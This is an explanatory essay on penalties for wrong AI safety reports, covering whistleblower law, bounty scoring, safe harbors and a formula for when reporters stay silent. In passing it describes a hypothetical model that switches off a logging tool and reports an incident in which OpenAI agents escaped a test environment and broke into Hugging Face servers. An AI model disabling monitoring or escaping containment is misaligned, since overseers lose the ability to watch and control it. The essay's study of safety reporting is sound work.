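# Setting penalties for wrong AI safety reports without driving out honest reporters and red-teamers

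## Wrong reports, penalties and why honest people stop reporting

AI companies, regulators and bounty programs learn about many dangers and flaws in AI systems from people who report them. Some are employees. Others are red-teamers, outside testers who attack or probe an AI system to find and report its flaws. A reporter is anyone, inside or outside, who passes on a suspected danger or flaw, and a wrong report is one that the reviewer does not uphold, for whatever reason. Every program that accepts reports needs a policy on what penalty, if any, a reporter faces for a wrong one.

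In a hypothetical case, an evaluator at an AI lab is testing a model three weeks before release. In 6 of 400 runs, the model switches off a logging tool that it had no reason to touch. She suspects that this will happen more often once customers give the model longer tasks and wider permissions, so she files a safety report. Two reviewers rerun the tests, see the behavior once in 300 runs and attribute it to a badly worded instruction. They do not uphold the report, although nobody yet knows whether they or the evaluator are right, and the release goes out four days late.

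The lab can thank her and close the file, or it can penalize her for the delay. If it penalizes her, her colleagues will learn that an unproven warning can be punished, and some of them will keep the next one to themselves. This loss of honest reports through fear of a penalty is called chilling. But if the lab never penalizes wrong reports, its reviewers may spend the following month on complaints that the people who filed them never bothered to check.

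### The ways a report can be wrong

A good-faith report is one that the reporter believes and has reasonable grounds for, even if it turns out to be wrong. A report is careless if the reporter skipped checks that a reasonable person would have done, for example if a tester saw one odd answer and never reran the prompt. A frivolous report has no plausible basis, whether or not the reporter believes it. In a knowingly false report, the reporter is lying.

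Whistleblower law mostly sorts reports along these lines. The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers protects reporters who had reasonable grounds, given what they knew at the time, to believe their report was true. They keep that protection if they make an honest mistake but lose it if they deliberately report something false, and their motive is irrelevant. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a drafting guide for legislators, recommends much the same test, based on what a reasonable person with a similar level of expertise would believe in equivalent circumstances. For the evaluator, that person would be another evaluator, not a member of the public.

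A careful, honest and accurate report can also fail because it is a duplicate of an earlier report or is out of scope, meaning that it concerns something the program does not accept. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their scope varied widely and was often ambiguous even to people who read the documentation closely. Google, for instance, defines four categories of prompt attack but accepts only three of them in its vulnerability program.

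The remaining kind of report is true but unproven, and the evaluator's may be one of these. To a reviewer, it looks like a mistake. The scoring rules of HackerOne, a platform through which outside testers report security flaws to companies, show how easily the two are confused. HackerOne gives each tester a reputation score, and its *Report States* lists how each outcome affects that score. The right-hand column below matches those outcomes to the kinds of report just described.

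| Outcome on HackerOne | Change in score | Reports likely to end there |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved | +7 | Correct reports |
| Informative | 0 | Accurate but out of scope; risks the company already accepts |
| Duplicate | +2, 0 or −5, depending mainly on the original | Accurate or mistaken repeats |
| Not applicable | −5 | Good-faith mistakes, careless reports, true but unproven reports |
| Spam | −10 | Frivolous or abusive reports |

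"Not applicable" means that the report contains no valid, reproducible issue and does not demonstrate a security consequence. The label does not depend on the author's effort, so a tester who was right but could not reproduce the flaw loses the same five points as one who never checked. But the tester loses no points if the reviewer asks for more information and the report lapses because none arrives within 30 days. A tester who closes their own invalid report also loses none, according to HackerOne's reputation table. This works much like a withdrawal window, a period after notice in which a reporter can take back a bad report without penalty.

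### What a penalty can consist of

The penalty, written f, is what the reporter loses under the rules if the reviewer does not uphold the report. It may be money, either a fine or a forfeited deposit that the reporter paid when filing. It may also be reputation points. A new HackerOne account starts with 100, so twenty "not applicable" closures with no successes would bring it to zero, the minimum, though the tester would keep access to the platform's core functions. A ban is harsher because it ends the tester's access to the program or to the model itself. An employer can also dismiss an employee, as AI labs have done in disputed cases.

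A company can also sue the person who reports a flaw, typically for breaching a confidentiality agreement or for breaking the terms of service while looking for the flaw. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue, report or ban a tester who follows stated rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) proposed legal and technical safe harbors as the minimum protection for outside evaluation of AI.

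Much of what a reporter stands to lose is outside the formal rules. The retaliation cost, P, is the informal harm they suffer whether or not the reviewer upholds the report, such as a stalled promotion, a transfer to a dull project, or colleagues who stop inviting them to meetings. Reporters still face this harm when a program sets f at zero.

Losing legal protection also works as a penalty, because it exposes the reporter to all the others. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, requires large developers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for warnings about catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that an employee may use the channel on a good-faith belief, but protection against retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". Someone who sincerely reports a worry on thin evidence has therefore used the channel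 properly, but has no claim under that section if the employer works out who they are and retaliates. The invented evaluator might also lack protection because testing models is her job. Ganz and Koch warn that where a statute does not expressly cover reports made as part of normal duties, an employer can argue that making them is not whistleblowing.

### Two errors

A reviewer deciding on penalties can penalize an honest reporter or let a frivolous one off by mistake. Both errors are possible because the reviewer can't observe intent and has to infer it from some text, perhaps a few logs and a failed attempt at reproduction. This evidence can look very similar for honest and frivolous reporters.

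As a made-up example, suppose a lab declines to uphold 100 reports in a year, 80 from honest people and 20 frivolous. If reviewers penalize every report that lacks a reproducible test, they might penalize 18 of the frivolous reports and 30 of the honest ones. If they penalize only reports whose authors clearly ran no test, they might penalize 6 frivolous reports and 1 honest one. The second policy spares 29 honest reporters but lets off 12 more frivolous ones. As long as some honest and frivolous reports look alike on the evidence reviewers have, changing the threshold can only reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Reducing both requires better evidence, which means more triage (sorting incoming reports and checking which are valid).

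Who gets penalized also depends on the mix of reporters. Under the harsher policy, honest people receive 30 of the 48 penalties because they wrote most of the reports. In a program flooded with AI-written submissions, the proportions could be reversed.

The choice of rule largely determines whether a program errs by penalizing honest mistakes or by excusing carelessness. A strict rule penalizes reporters whenever a report is wrong, however careful they were. A negligence rule penalizes them only if the report is wrong and they were careless. A knowledge rule penalizes them only if they knew the report was false, which protects nearly all honest reporters but also excuses careless ones.

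The errors also differ in how visible they are. Managers can count the frivolous reports in their queue. Penalizing an honest reporter does harm by discouraging other people from reporting, and managers have no record of the reports those people would have written.

Upholding every report doesn't solve the problem either. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, point out that if regulators punish companies on false tips often enough, a company can expect to be punished whether or not it complies, so it has less reason to comply. Ignoring true tips, on the other hand, reduces what a reporter can expect to gain from coming forward.

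*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) gives the most explicit model of a reviewer in this position. It treats reporting in Britain's National Health Service as a repeated game between a whistleblower, managers and colleagues. The whistleblower gains if managers validate the report, is punished if they decline it, and suffers some personal harm either way. Managers cannot see directly how serious the problem is or whether the whistleblower is genuine or vexatious. They start from a general belief about how many reports are genuine and revise it according to how many colleagues back this one. In the model, investigating every report is not worthwhile.

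Colleagues are poor witnesses because testifying exposes their own conduct to scrutiny. Even those who privately believe the report may keep quiet, and managers then read the silence as a sign that the report is bad. One finding is that stronger job protection can bring in more reports without changing the validation rate. More people would then have made a report that managers declined, and each would be exposed to whatever penalty applies to wrong reports.

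Ercole also argues that when managers move on, their successors inherit files that give outcomes without the reasoning behind them. Each ambiguous verdict of "unsubstantiated" then lowers the next manager's trust in reports from that organization, even if some of those reports were true. The argument is theoretical and concerns hospitals, but the mechanism requires only files that record verdicts without reasons and turnover among the people who judge reports, and an AI lab could easily have both.

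### Why AI safety reports are hard to judge

AI safety reporters often warn about harm that has not happened yet, whereas a hospital whistleblower can often point to patients who have already been harmed. US law protects government contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a government-led effort to build artificial general intelligence, questions whether many AI warnings could meet that test, because the nature and timing of the risks are hard to establish in advance and experts disagree about them. It cites a proposal to require instead that the reporter reasonably believe disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

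SB 53 sets a higher bar. For a report that alleges no breach of law, the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. LawAI expects this to discourage reporting, because the harm from a novel and probabilistic risk is so hard to calculate. For example, an evaluator who finds that a model sometimes disables a logging tool would find it hard to show that this endangers more than 50 people.

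Warnings about unlikely dangers are also hard to judge after the event. Suppose 50 evaluators each warn of a separate danger and each correctly puts the chance of disaster at 2 percent. On average, one disaster happens and the other 49 reports look wrong in hindsight, though all 50 evaluators had the odds right and most people would want to hear about a 2 percent chance of catastrophe. A reviewer who judges the reports by what happens is largely grading luck. If the lab quietly fixes the problem after the warning, the outcome can't show whether the warning was right.

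The European Union's directive partly addresses this. It protects people who raise reasonable suspicions without positive evidence, but not those who pass on rumors. It also covers breaches that have not yet occurred but are very likely to, though a 2 percent danger would probably not count as "very likely". The directive applies to breaches of law, and Ganz and Koch observe that in AI there is often no law yet to break. Before a system's release, even a conscientious employee may be unable to tell whether they have reasonable cause to report it. Beri and Baker therefore suggest an advisory body that potential reporters could consult first.

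*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) described AI development as often opaque to outsiders, who struggle to verify what a developer claims. The same opacity makes it hard for a red-teamer to prove a flaw, because the company holds the training records and internal test results that would settle the question. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location. Of these details, most forms have a structured field only for the model's name, so a report can fail because it lacks a detail that nobody requested. Longer forms would help reviewers but put off reporters, who asked for simplicity. The surveyed forms had between 7 and 53 fields.

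The lab may also be judging a complaint about itself. OpenAI (2026) states that its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of legal or policy violations, and that certain issues may also go to the audit committee of its board. Its policy forbids retaliation. Ganz and Koch would make the internal channel independent of both executives and the legal team, preferably under the board. The European Union's directive also calls for independence and no conflict of interest, but it allows a legal officer to do the job in a smaller company. Penalties make the conflict of interest worse, because a finding that the report was wrong, which already clears the lab, would also give it grounds to act against the person who complained.

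### Who gains from a true report

If the evaluator is right and the lab acts on her report, the benefits go mostly to customers and strangers. Her own reward, R, is whatever she gains when the reviewer upholds the report, such as a bounty, some credit or just the satisfaction of having been useful. But she bears almost all the downsides of reporting, so a penalty can deter her from reporting even when it is small compared with the harm at stake. For example, a red-teamer who can hope for a $2,000 bounty has no financial reason to take on $3,000 worth of risk, even to prevent millions of dollars of harm to others.

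In 2020 Brundage and colleagues wrote that outsiders had "too little incentive, and no formal process" to look for safety problems in AI systems and report them. Formal processes now exist, but Longpre and colleagues found that they still leave much of the unpaid work to the finder. One flaw can affect many companies' models, but recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a conscientious finder has to fill in a separate form for each company. Only 3 of the 12 systems let the reporter stay anonymous.

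Some people report for moral reasons despite the personal risk. Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers, drawn at random from public lists of notable cases between 1978 and 2020, and judged that at least 87 percent had acted partly for moral reasons. Money was a motive in 27 percent of cases, though it was rarely offered. Between 57 and 67 percent suffered retaliation. Their main reasons for hesitating were fear of retaliation (at least 43 percent), social cost (at least 47 percent) and doubt that anyone would act on the report (at least 40 percent).

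Ganz and Koch call that last doubt the primary deterrent to whistleblowing, and the European Union's directive lists it among the main ones. It especially deters people with moral motives, because someone who reports to prevent harm achieves nothing if the report goes unread. A penalty for being wrong gives them another reason to stay silent when they already doubt that reporting will do any good.

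The sample is small and leans toward famous cases. It includes only people who reported despite their fears and whose reports had some effect, so it leaves out anyone who stayed silent because of the same fears.

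## What employees and outside testers already risk when they report

Any new penalty for wrong reports would add to what reporters already risk. An employee can lose their job, company shares and sometimes the right to stay in the country. An outside tester can lose access to the model, and in some cases the company can sue them.

### Company shares and promises of silence

When Daniel Kokotajlo left his research job at OpenAI in 2024, he had already earned nearly $2 million in company equity. He put that money at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had given him little protection. Such an agreement covers true criticism as well as false, so being right would not have helped him.

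In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it protects people who report illegal acts, and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to set up a way to report concerns anonymously to their boards, regulators and an independent organization, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed. They accepted that people should first use an internal process if an adequate one existed.

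Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2024) that the company had developed a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that its communications and lobbying teams had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. This is one person's account, and it concerns publishing research rather than reporting internally.

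AI companies have unusual leverage over their staff because so much of staff pay is equity. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put median total pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 percent of it (roughly $245,000 to $317,000) in equity. At a lab whose shares do not trade publicly, employees often depend on company-arranged sales to sell their equity, so the company can put pressure on an employee without firing anyone.

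Confidentiality agreements can also silence people even when no court would enforce them. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the US Government Accountability Office found in March 2026 that sweeping agreements deter reporting because employees do not know the agreements are unenforceable. The US Securities and Exchange Commission treats imposing a silencing agreement as a violation, even if it never silences anyone. One of its cases in fiscal year 2024 ended in an $18 million penalty. The AI whistleblower bills before Congress would bar companies from enforcing such agreements against whistleblowers, but not from writing them. An employee deciding whether to speak would still have to weigh the risk of a lawsuit, even one the company would eventually lose.

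### Dismissals at OpenAI

In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, who had both worked on safety, for allegedly leaking confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*.

In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that in the weeks before, she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. KFGO, a broadcaster summarizing a Wall Street Journal report, identified the product as AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she had raised. She called the discrimination accusation "absolutely false".

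In October 2026 OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. An Associated Press story on ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what information was involved.

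Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job and that he received no further details. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes the company fired all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

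### Punishing the manner of a report

OpenAI publicly attributed these dismissals to leaks, discrimination and the mishandling of information. It did not say that any of the six had been wrong about a danger. A rule against penalizing wrong reports would therefore not have applied to any of the cases, even if the employees' accounts are accurate. An employer who wants to get rid of a critic can avoid such a rule by punishing how the critic delivered the warning.

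Nobody outside the company can tell from the public record whether that happened here. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't publish, and an employee who warns of a serious danger can also have broken a serious rule. Companies also need rules about sharing information, because a safety researcher's files may contain customers' conversations, details of unfixed security holes, or prompts that get a model to help with a weapon. A policy that excused any disclosure made in the name of safety would let a careless employee do real damage.

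Safety work consists largely of showing sensitive material to people who can check it, so a determined manager can find some breach of procedure behind almost any well-documented warning. Suppose the evaluator in the earlier example sends her logs to an engineer on another team to ask whether the logging tool was faulty. If the engineer lacked permission to see the logs, the lab can discipline the evaluator for sending them and never mention her report.

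When a company says it dismissed a critic for a breach, it is useful to check how it treated other employees who committed the same breach. If ten employees sent similar files to outside partners last year and the company dismissed only the one who had raised a safety concern, the files were probably not the real reason. Colleagues who hear about a dismissal can't make this comparison because the company holds the disciplinary records. An outside reviewer with access to those records could, though a small team may have no comparable cases.

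The three researchers said they feared that communications about their dismissals had discouraged people at OpenAI from disagreeing openly about safety. If an employer keeps its reasons confidential, a justified dismissal can frighten as many colleagues into silence as an unjustified one.

Protection also depends on who receives the report. California's SB 53 protects disclosures to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a covered role who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. Neither SB 53 nor the proposed federal law lists private evaluators such as METR. An employee with excellent evidence could therefore lose protection by giving it to the people best able to assess it. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that a warning should be protected whichever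 channel it goes through, because US law punishes workers who report to the wrong audience.

### What the law protects now

The United States has no single federal whistleblower law. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers only government employees, and federal protections for private-sector workers generally apply to specific kinds of wrongdoing. An AI worker's protection therefore depends heavily on where they work. The table compares three laws in force with the main federal proposal.

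| Law | Whom it covers | What the reporter must believe | What the reporter can obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Reasonable cause to believe in a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or in a breach of the state's frontier AI law | Damages, legal fees, early court orders |
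| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, many individual contractors | Reasonable belief in a breach of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Reinstatement, back pay, legal fees, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, volunteers, shareholders, some relatives and helpers | Reasonable grounds to believe that information about a breach of EU law is true | Compensation and interim relief through national courts |
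| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (federal bill) | Current and former employees, independent contractors | Reasonable belief in an AI security lapse, a breach of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, damages, legal fees |

#### California

SB 53 protects only employees with certain job duties, which it describes vaguely. LawAI notes that a court could read the description to include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only members of a safety team who work on catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report illegal conduct, including breaches of SB 53.

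That gives employees a reason to report a breach of law, where they can, rather than a danger. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If the framework at the hypothetical evaluator's lab requires staff to resolve any unexplained loss of monitoring before a release, she can report that the lab ignored its own rule. She would need reasonable cause to believe this, but would not have to estimate casualties.

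The statute protects against pretextual dismissal mainly through its burden of proof, set out in AGORA's copy of *California SB 53* (2025). The employee must first show that the protected report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate and independent reasons. An employer that cites mishandled files must therefore prove both that the mishandling happened and that it would have dismissed the employee for it even without the report.

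A judge can also issue a temporary order before the case ends if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. In deciding, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The order does not stop the company from dismissing the employee for conduct "unrelated to the claim of the retaliation". The company and the employee could argue at length over whether the way the employee shared evidence of a danger is unrelated to reporting it.

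The California Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each violation of SB 53's whistleblower protections, while other violations of the law carry penalties of up to $1 million. Large developers under the law have annual revenue above $500 million, so LawAI expects any real deterrence to come from employees' own lawsuits. Legislators lowered the $1 million maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

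SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. An employee's mistaken warning needs similar grounds to be protected, although the employee usually has much less of the relevant evidence.

#### New York

New York's general law is broader in that it covers many contractors and protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. According to LawAI, danger to a single person is enough, whereas SB 53 requires danger to more than 50. An employee must usually make a good-faith effort to alert the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions for cases such as imminent and serious danger.

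The same law lets a court order an employee to pay the employer's legal fees if the employee's retaliation lawsuit had no basis in law or fact. Ganz and Koch recommend that only the employee be able to recover fees. New York's rule may deter baseless suits, but a fired employee with a doubtful case also has to consider the risk of paying for the company's lawyers.

In September 2026, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, which accepts anonymous complaints. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a staff report on the news site FingerLakes1.com, says the invitation extends to any worker with relevant inside knowledge. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, will require large developers to disclose their safety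 measures and promptly report safety incidents. Employees will then have more breaches of law to report.

Anonymity helps prevent retaliation against a reporter, whereas a lawsuit can only compensate for it afterwards. Anonymity works less well when few people could have known the facts. If only three people had access to an evaluator's 400 test runs, a complaint that mentions six failures in 400 runs nearly identifies her.

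#### The European Union

The EU directive's reasonable-grounds test applies to a much wider group than SB 53 does, including contractors and volunteers. The directive can also protect relatives who might suffer work-related retaliation. LawAI considers the lack of family protection in SB 53 a serious deterrent to reporting in the San Francisco Bay Area, where both spouses often work in AI. Under the directive, once a reporter shows that they made a report and suffered harm, the employer has to prove that it had duly justified grounds for the action that caused the harm.

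Since August 2026 the directive has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An evaluator in Europe could report that her employer had skipped that work. The organization that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and generally give feedback within three months. These deadlines address the fear that nobody will act on a report, but the recipient may still lack the expertise to judge it.

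The directive also protects some people who go public, for example when earlier reports produced no appropriate action or the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch advise against copying this in the United States, where it has no precedent. Yet both co-wrote *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), which was published the same month and proposes adding a similar protection to the federal bill.

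#### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate in May 2025. It would protect anyone who reports what they reasonably believe to be an AI security vulnerability or an "AI violation" to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress or a suitable person inside the company. Employees could not sign these rights away, and companies could not force them into private arbitration.

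The bill's definition of a violation could leave the invented evaluator unprotected. Unless someone has broken federal law, the bill protects only reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Her lab did respond by rerunning the tests. Gitau and colleagues warn that an employer could point to even a cosmetic response and argue that the whistleblower has no protection. They would delete the phrase, which has no precedent in federal whistleblower law, so that reporting the danger itself would be enough.

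The bill also protects only a "lawful act" of providing information. This sensibly excludes theft and hacking, but it gives an employer another way to attack how an employee reported, by claiming that the employee obtained or sent the evidence illegally.

The value of the remedy depends on whether courts count equity. An engineer who earns $557,000 a year, half of it in equity, and wins after a year out of work would receive about $557,000 in double back pay if the court counts only the cash salary, and about $1.1 million if it also counts the equity. Ganz and Koch think existing case law makes recovery of lost equity likely, but the law on unvested equity, which an employee has not yet earned outright, is unsettled. Both groups of writers want the statute to mention equity explicitly.

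A visa worker who is fired for reporting may have to leave the United States before they can go to court. A fired worker on an H-1B, a common visa for skilled staff, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave. Under the bill, a worker must first complain to the Department of Labor and can go to court only if the department has issued no final decision after 180 days. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose that the law forbid retaliation through immigration status and allow early court orders. They also propose treating any punishment within 90 days of a report as retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

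Congress had not passed the bill by August 2026. In May 2026 the last action listed by BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, was the bill's referral to a Senate committee a year earlier. In June Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Sayidali and colleagues considered the original bill's best chance of a vote. If the original bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

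Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes a broader proposal from October 2026 that is not specific to AI. The bill would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at current or former workplaces under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency.

### Testers who do not work for the lab

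Independent evaluation organizations often test a model before release under an agreement with its developer. Their staff may notice that the developer has reported results selectively or designed a test that understates what the model can do. But the developer does not employ them, so Gitau and colleagues argue that, on a plain reading, the federal bill would not protect them against the developer, and SB 53 does not protect them either.

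Reinstatement and back pay would not help outside evaluators much. The lab can't fire another organization's employee, but it can end the partnership, and the evaluator's own employer may then have a reason to be angry with them. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would let these people sue in federal court and extend the ban on retaliation to any organization that can influence their work through a contract.

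Experience with financial whistleblowers suggests that gaps in who the law covers matter. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the complainant worked for a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court confirmed that it also covered employees of a public company's contractors.

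#### Losing an account

Independent researchers usually use a model through an ordinary account, and the terms of service may forbid the tests they need to run. To find out whether a model will help with a cyberattack, a tester may have to ask it for help with one, perhaps hundreds of times with different wording. A criminal might send the same prompts, so an automated misuse detector may flag them, and the company may suspend the account before the tester has reported anything.

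Suspending a tester's account can also leave their report without enough evidence. Suppose a tester finds a dangerous answer on the 40th attempt and the company suspends the account on the 45th. The tester can no longer measure how often the answer appears or check whether it survives a model update. The reviewer then receives a screenshot and a claim that nobody can reproduce. That report is likely to look like a mistake, which makes the tester more likely to be penalized a second time.

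Invited red-teamers also depend on the company's permission. Sayidali and colleagues accept that breaking the terms can be a fair reason to end someone's access, but they worry that a lab can use the same terms against a researcher who finds something inconvenient, much as an employer can use an information policy against a critic.

#### Computer-misuse and copyright law

The main US computer-misuse law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, forbids people to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the access they have. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and companies can sue. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their access when they obtain information from parts of a system that are off limits to them, but not when they use permitted access for a forbidden purpose.

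This makes it harder to treat an ordinary prompt as a computer crime just because it breaks the terms of service. A tester who persuades an AI agent to open another customer's files faces much more legal risk, because those files were off limits. As AI systems gain access to email, documents and payment accounts, more safety tests will come close to accessing data that is off limits.

Since 2022, the US Justice Department has directed federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy does not stop a company from suing. Its definition of good-faith research concerns security flaws, so a researcher who tests whether a chatbot encourages self-harm can't be sure that the policy applies.

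Copyright law adds a smaller risk for outside testers, since an account ban is a more immediate threat to most of them. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act restricts bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, with an exemption for good-faith security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend a further exemption for research on bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI. It concluded that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, not from the ban on bypassing locks.

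If an image model produces sexual images of children, anyone who possesses them or submits them as proof may be committing a crime, even if they want the company to fix the flaw. Of the 12 reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, gave guidance about such material. Google sends researchers who find illegal content to a separate legal reporting process.

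### Reporting schemes and legal safe harbors

A reporting form can reduce some of these risks by asking for less information about the reporter. Among the AI developers' forms in that survey, only Anthropic's allowed anonymous reports. Many researchers did not know the labs' reporting channels existed, and some flaws ended up on social media instead. Nine of the 12 systems allowed public disclosure, but researchers complained that the rules on disclosure and anonymity were unclear. A tester who misunderstands the rules can break them by accident.

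FLARE-AI, the reporting tool that Longpre and colleagues built, addresses part of the problem. If a flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the form directs the reporter to the proper authorities early on and does not accept the submission. Other reporters can write and download a report without identifying themselves or leaving a copy on the server, then choose who receives it. The form has only six required fields. But the tool cannot stop a company that discovers a reporter's identity from suing or banning them, and Longpre and colleagues still consider safe harbors essential.

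The 2024 proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, also led by Shayne Longpre, called for a technical safe harbor alongside a legal one. Under the technical safe harbor, developers would protect good-faith safety research from account suspensions. Developers could let universities or other trusted organizations vouch for researchers in advance, so that they do not pick their own critics. They could also offer suspended researchers an appeals process that explains the suspension and provides an independent review.

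The technical part matters because a promise not to sue is of little use to a tester who has lost access to the model. Unlike the legal part, it also creates a danger that a criminal could obtain a protected account and use it to collect harmful answers without being banned. Vouching reduces that danger but favors people at well-known institutions, and the independent testers it leaves out may be the ones who most need protection.

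When the proposal appeared, several leading developers already had safe harbors for traditional security research, such as finding a way to steal customer data, but many of these did not clearly cover tests for bias or harmful answers. After seeing an early draft of the proposal, OpenAI widened its wording to include research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Some companies reserved the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which left testers relying on the judgment of the company they had just criticized.

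HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for AI research in January 2026. A company that adopts it promises to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, take no legal action over it, and waive conflicting terms of service. It also promises to support the researcher if someone else brings a claim over authorized work. The promise covers only AI systems the company owns or controls. If a tester attacks a shopping assistant a retailer built on another company's model, the model developer's safe harbor does not bind the retailer.

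A private promise of safe harbor does not bind prosecutors, and a tester who breaks its rules may lose protection altogether. For example, a safe harbor may cover testers only if they stop as soon as private data appears. A tester who copies 50 records to prove a flaw could then lose protection, even though the records would make the report easier to verify.

### Existing risks by type of reporter

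The table assumes a reporter in the United States unless it mentions the EU. A person can belong to more than one row.

| Reporter | What they can lose now | Protection they may have | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety employee at a California lab | Job, future pay, equity | SB 53 and the state's general whistleblower law | High threshold for danger; the employer may cite the manner of the report |
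| Other employee at a California lab | Job, future pay, equity | The general law, for reports of illegal conduct | No clear protection for warnings about lawful dangers |
| Employee on a work visa | All of the above and the right to stay | The same as colleagues | The visa may run out before a court acts |
| Individual contractor | Current contract and future work | New York law or the EU directive, depending on location | SB 53 excludes contractors |
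| Employee of an outside evaluation organization | Access to the model, the partnership with the lab, their own job | Contract terms; possibly the EU directive | The lab is not their employer |
| Invited red-teamer or bounty hunter | Account, bounty, future invitations | The program's safe harbor, if it has one | The company may decide whether the tester acted in good faith |
| Uninvited researcher | Account, legal costs, in some cases prosecution | A published safe harbor; Justice Department policy on security research | Tests for harmful behavior may fall outside both |

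## How large a penalty can be before honest reporters leave

Reporters who already risk their jobs, equity or accounts will stay silent if the extra penalty exceeds some limit. Simple algebra gives that limit for a reporter who cares only about personal gains and losses.

### The reporter's choice

Let p be the chance that the reviewer upholds the report. The reporter gains the reward R with chance p, loses the penalty f with chance 1 − p and suffers the retaliation cost P either way, so on average filing is worth:

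pR − (1 − p)f − P

Staying silent is worth nothing, so the reporter files only if this sum is positive. That requires p(R + f) to be greater than f + P, which gives the participation condition:

p > (f + P) / (R + f)

The right-hand side is the lowest chance of success at which filing is worthwhile. Suppose a red-teamer hopes for a $2,000 bounty and expects about $500 worth of trouble with her account whatever the outcome. With no penalty, she needs a 25 percent chance of success. A $500 penalty raises that to 40 percent.

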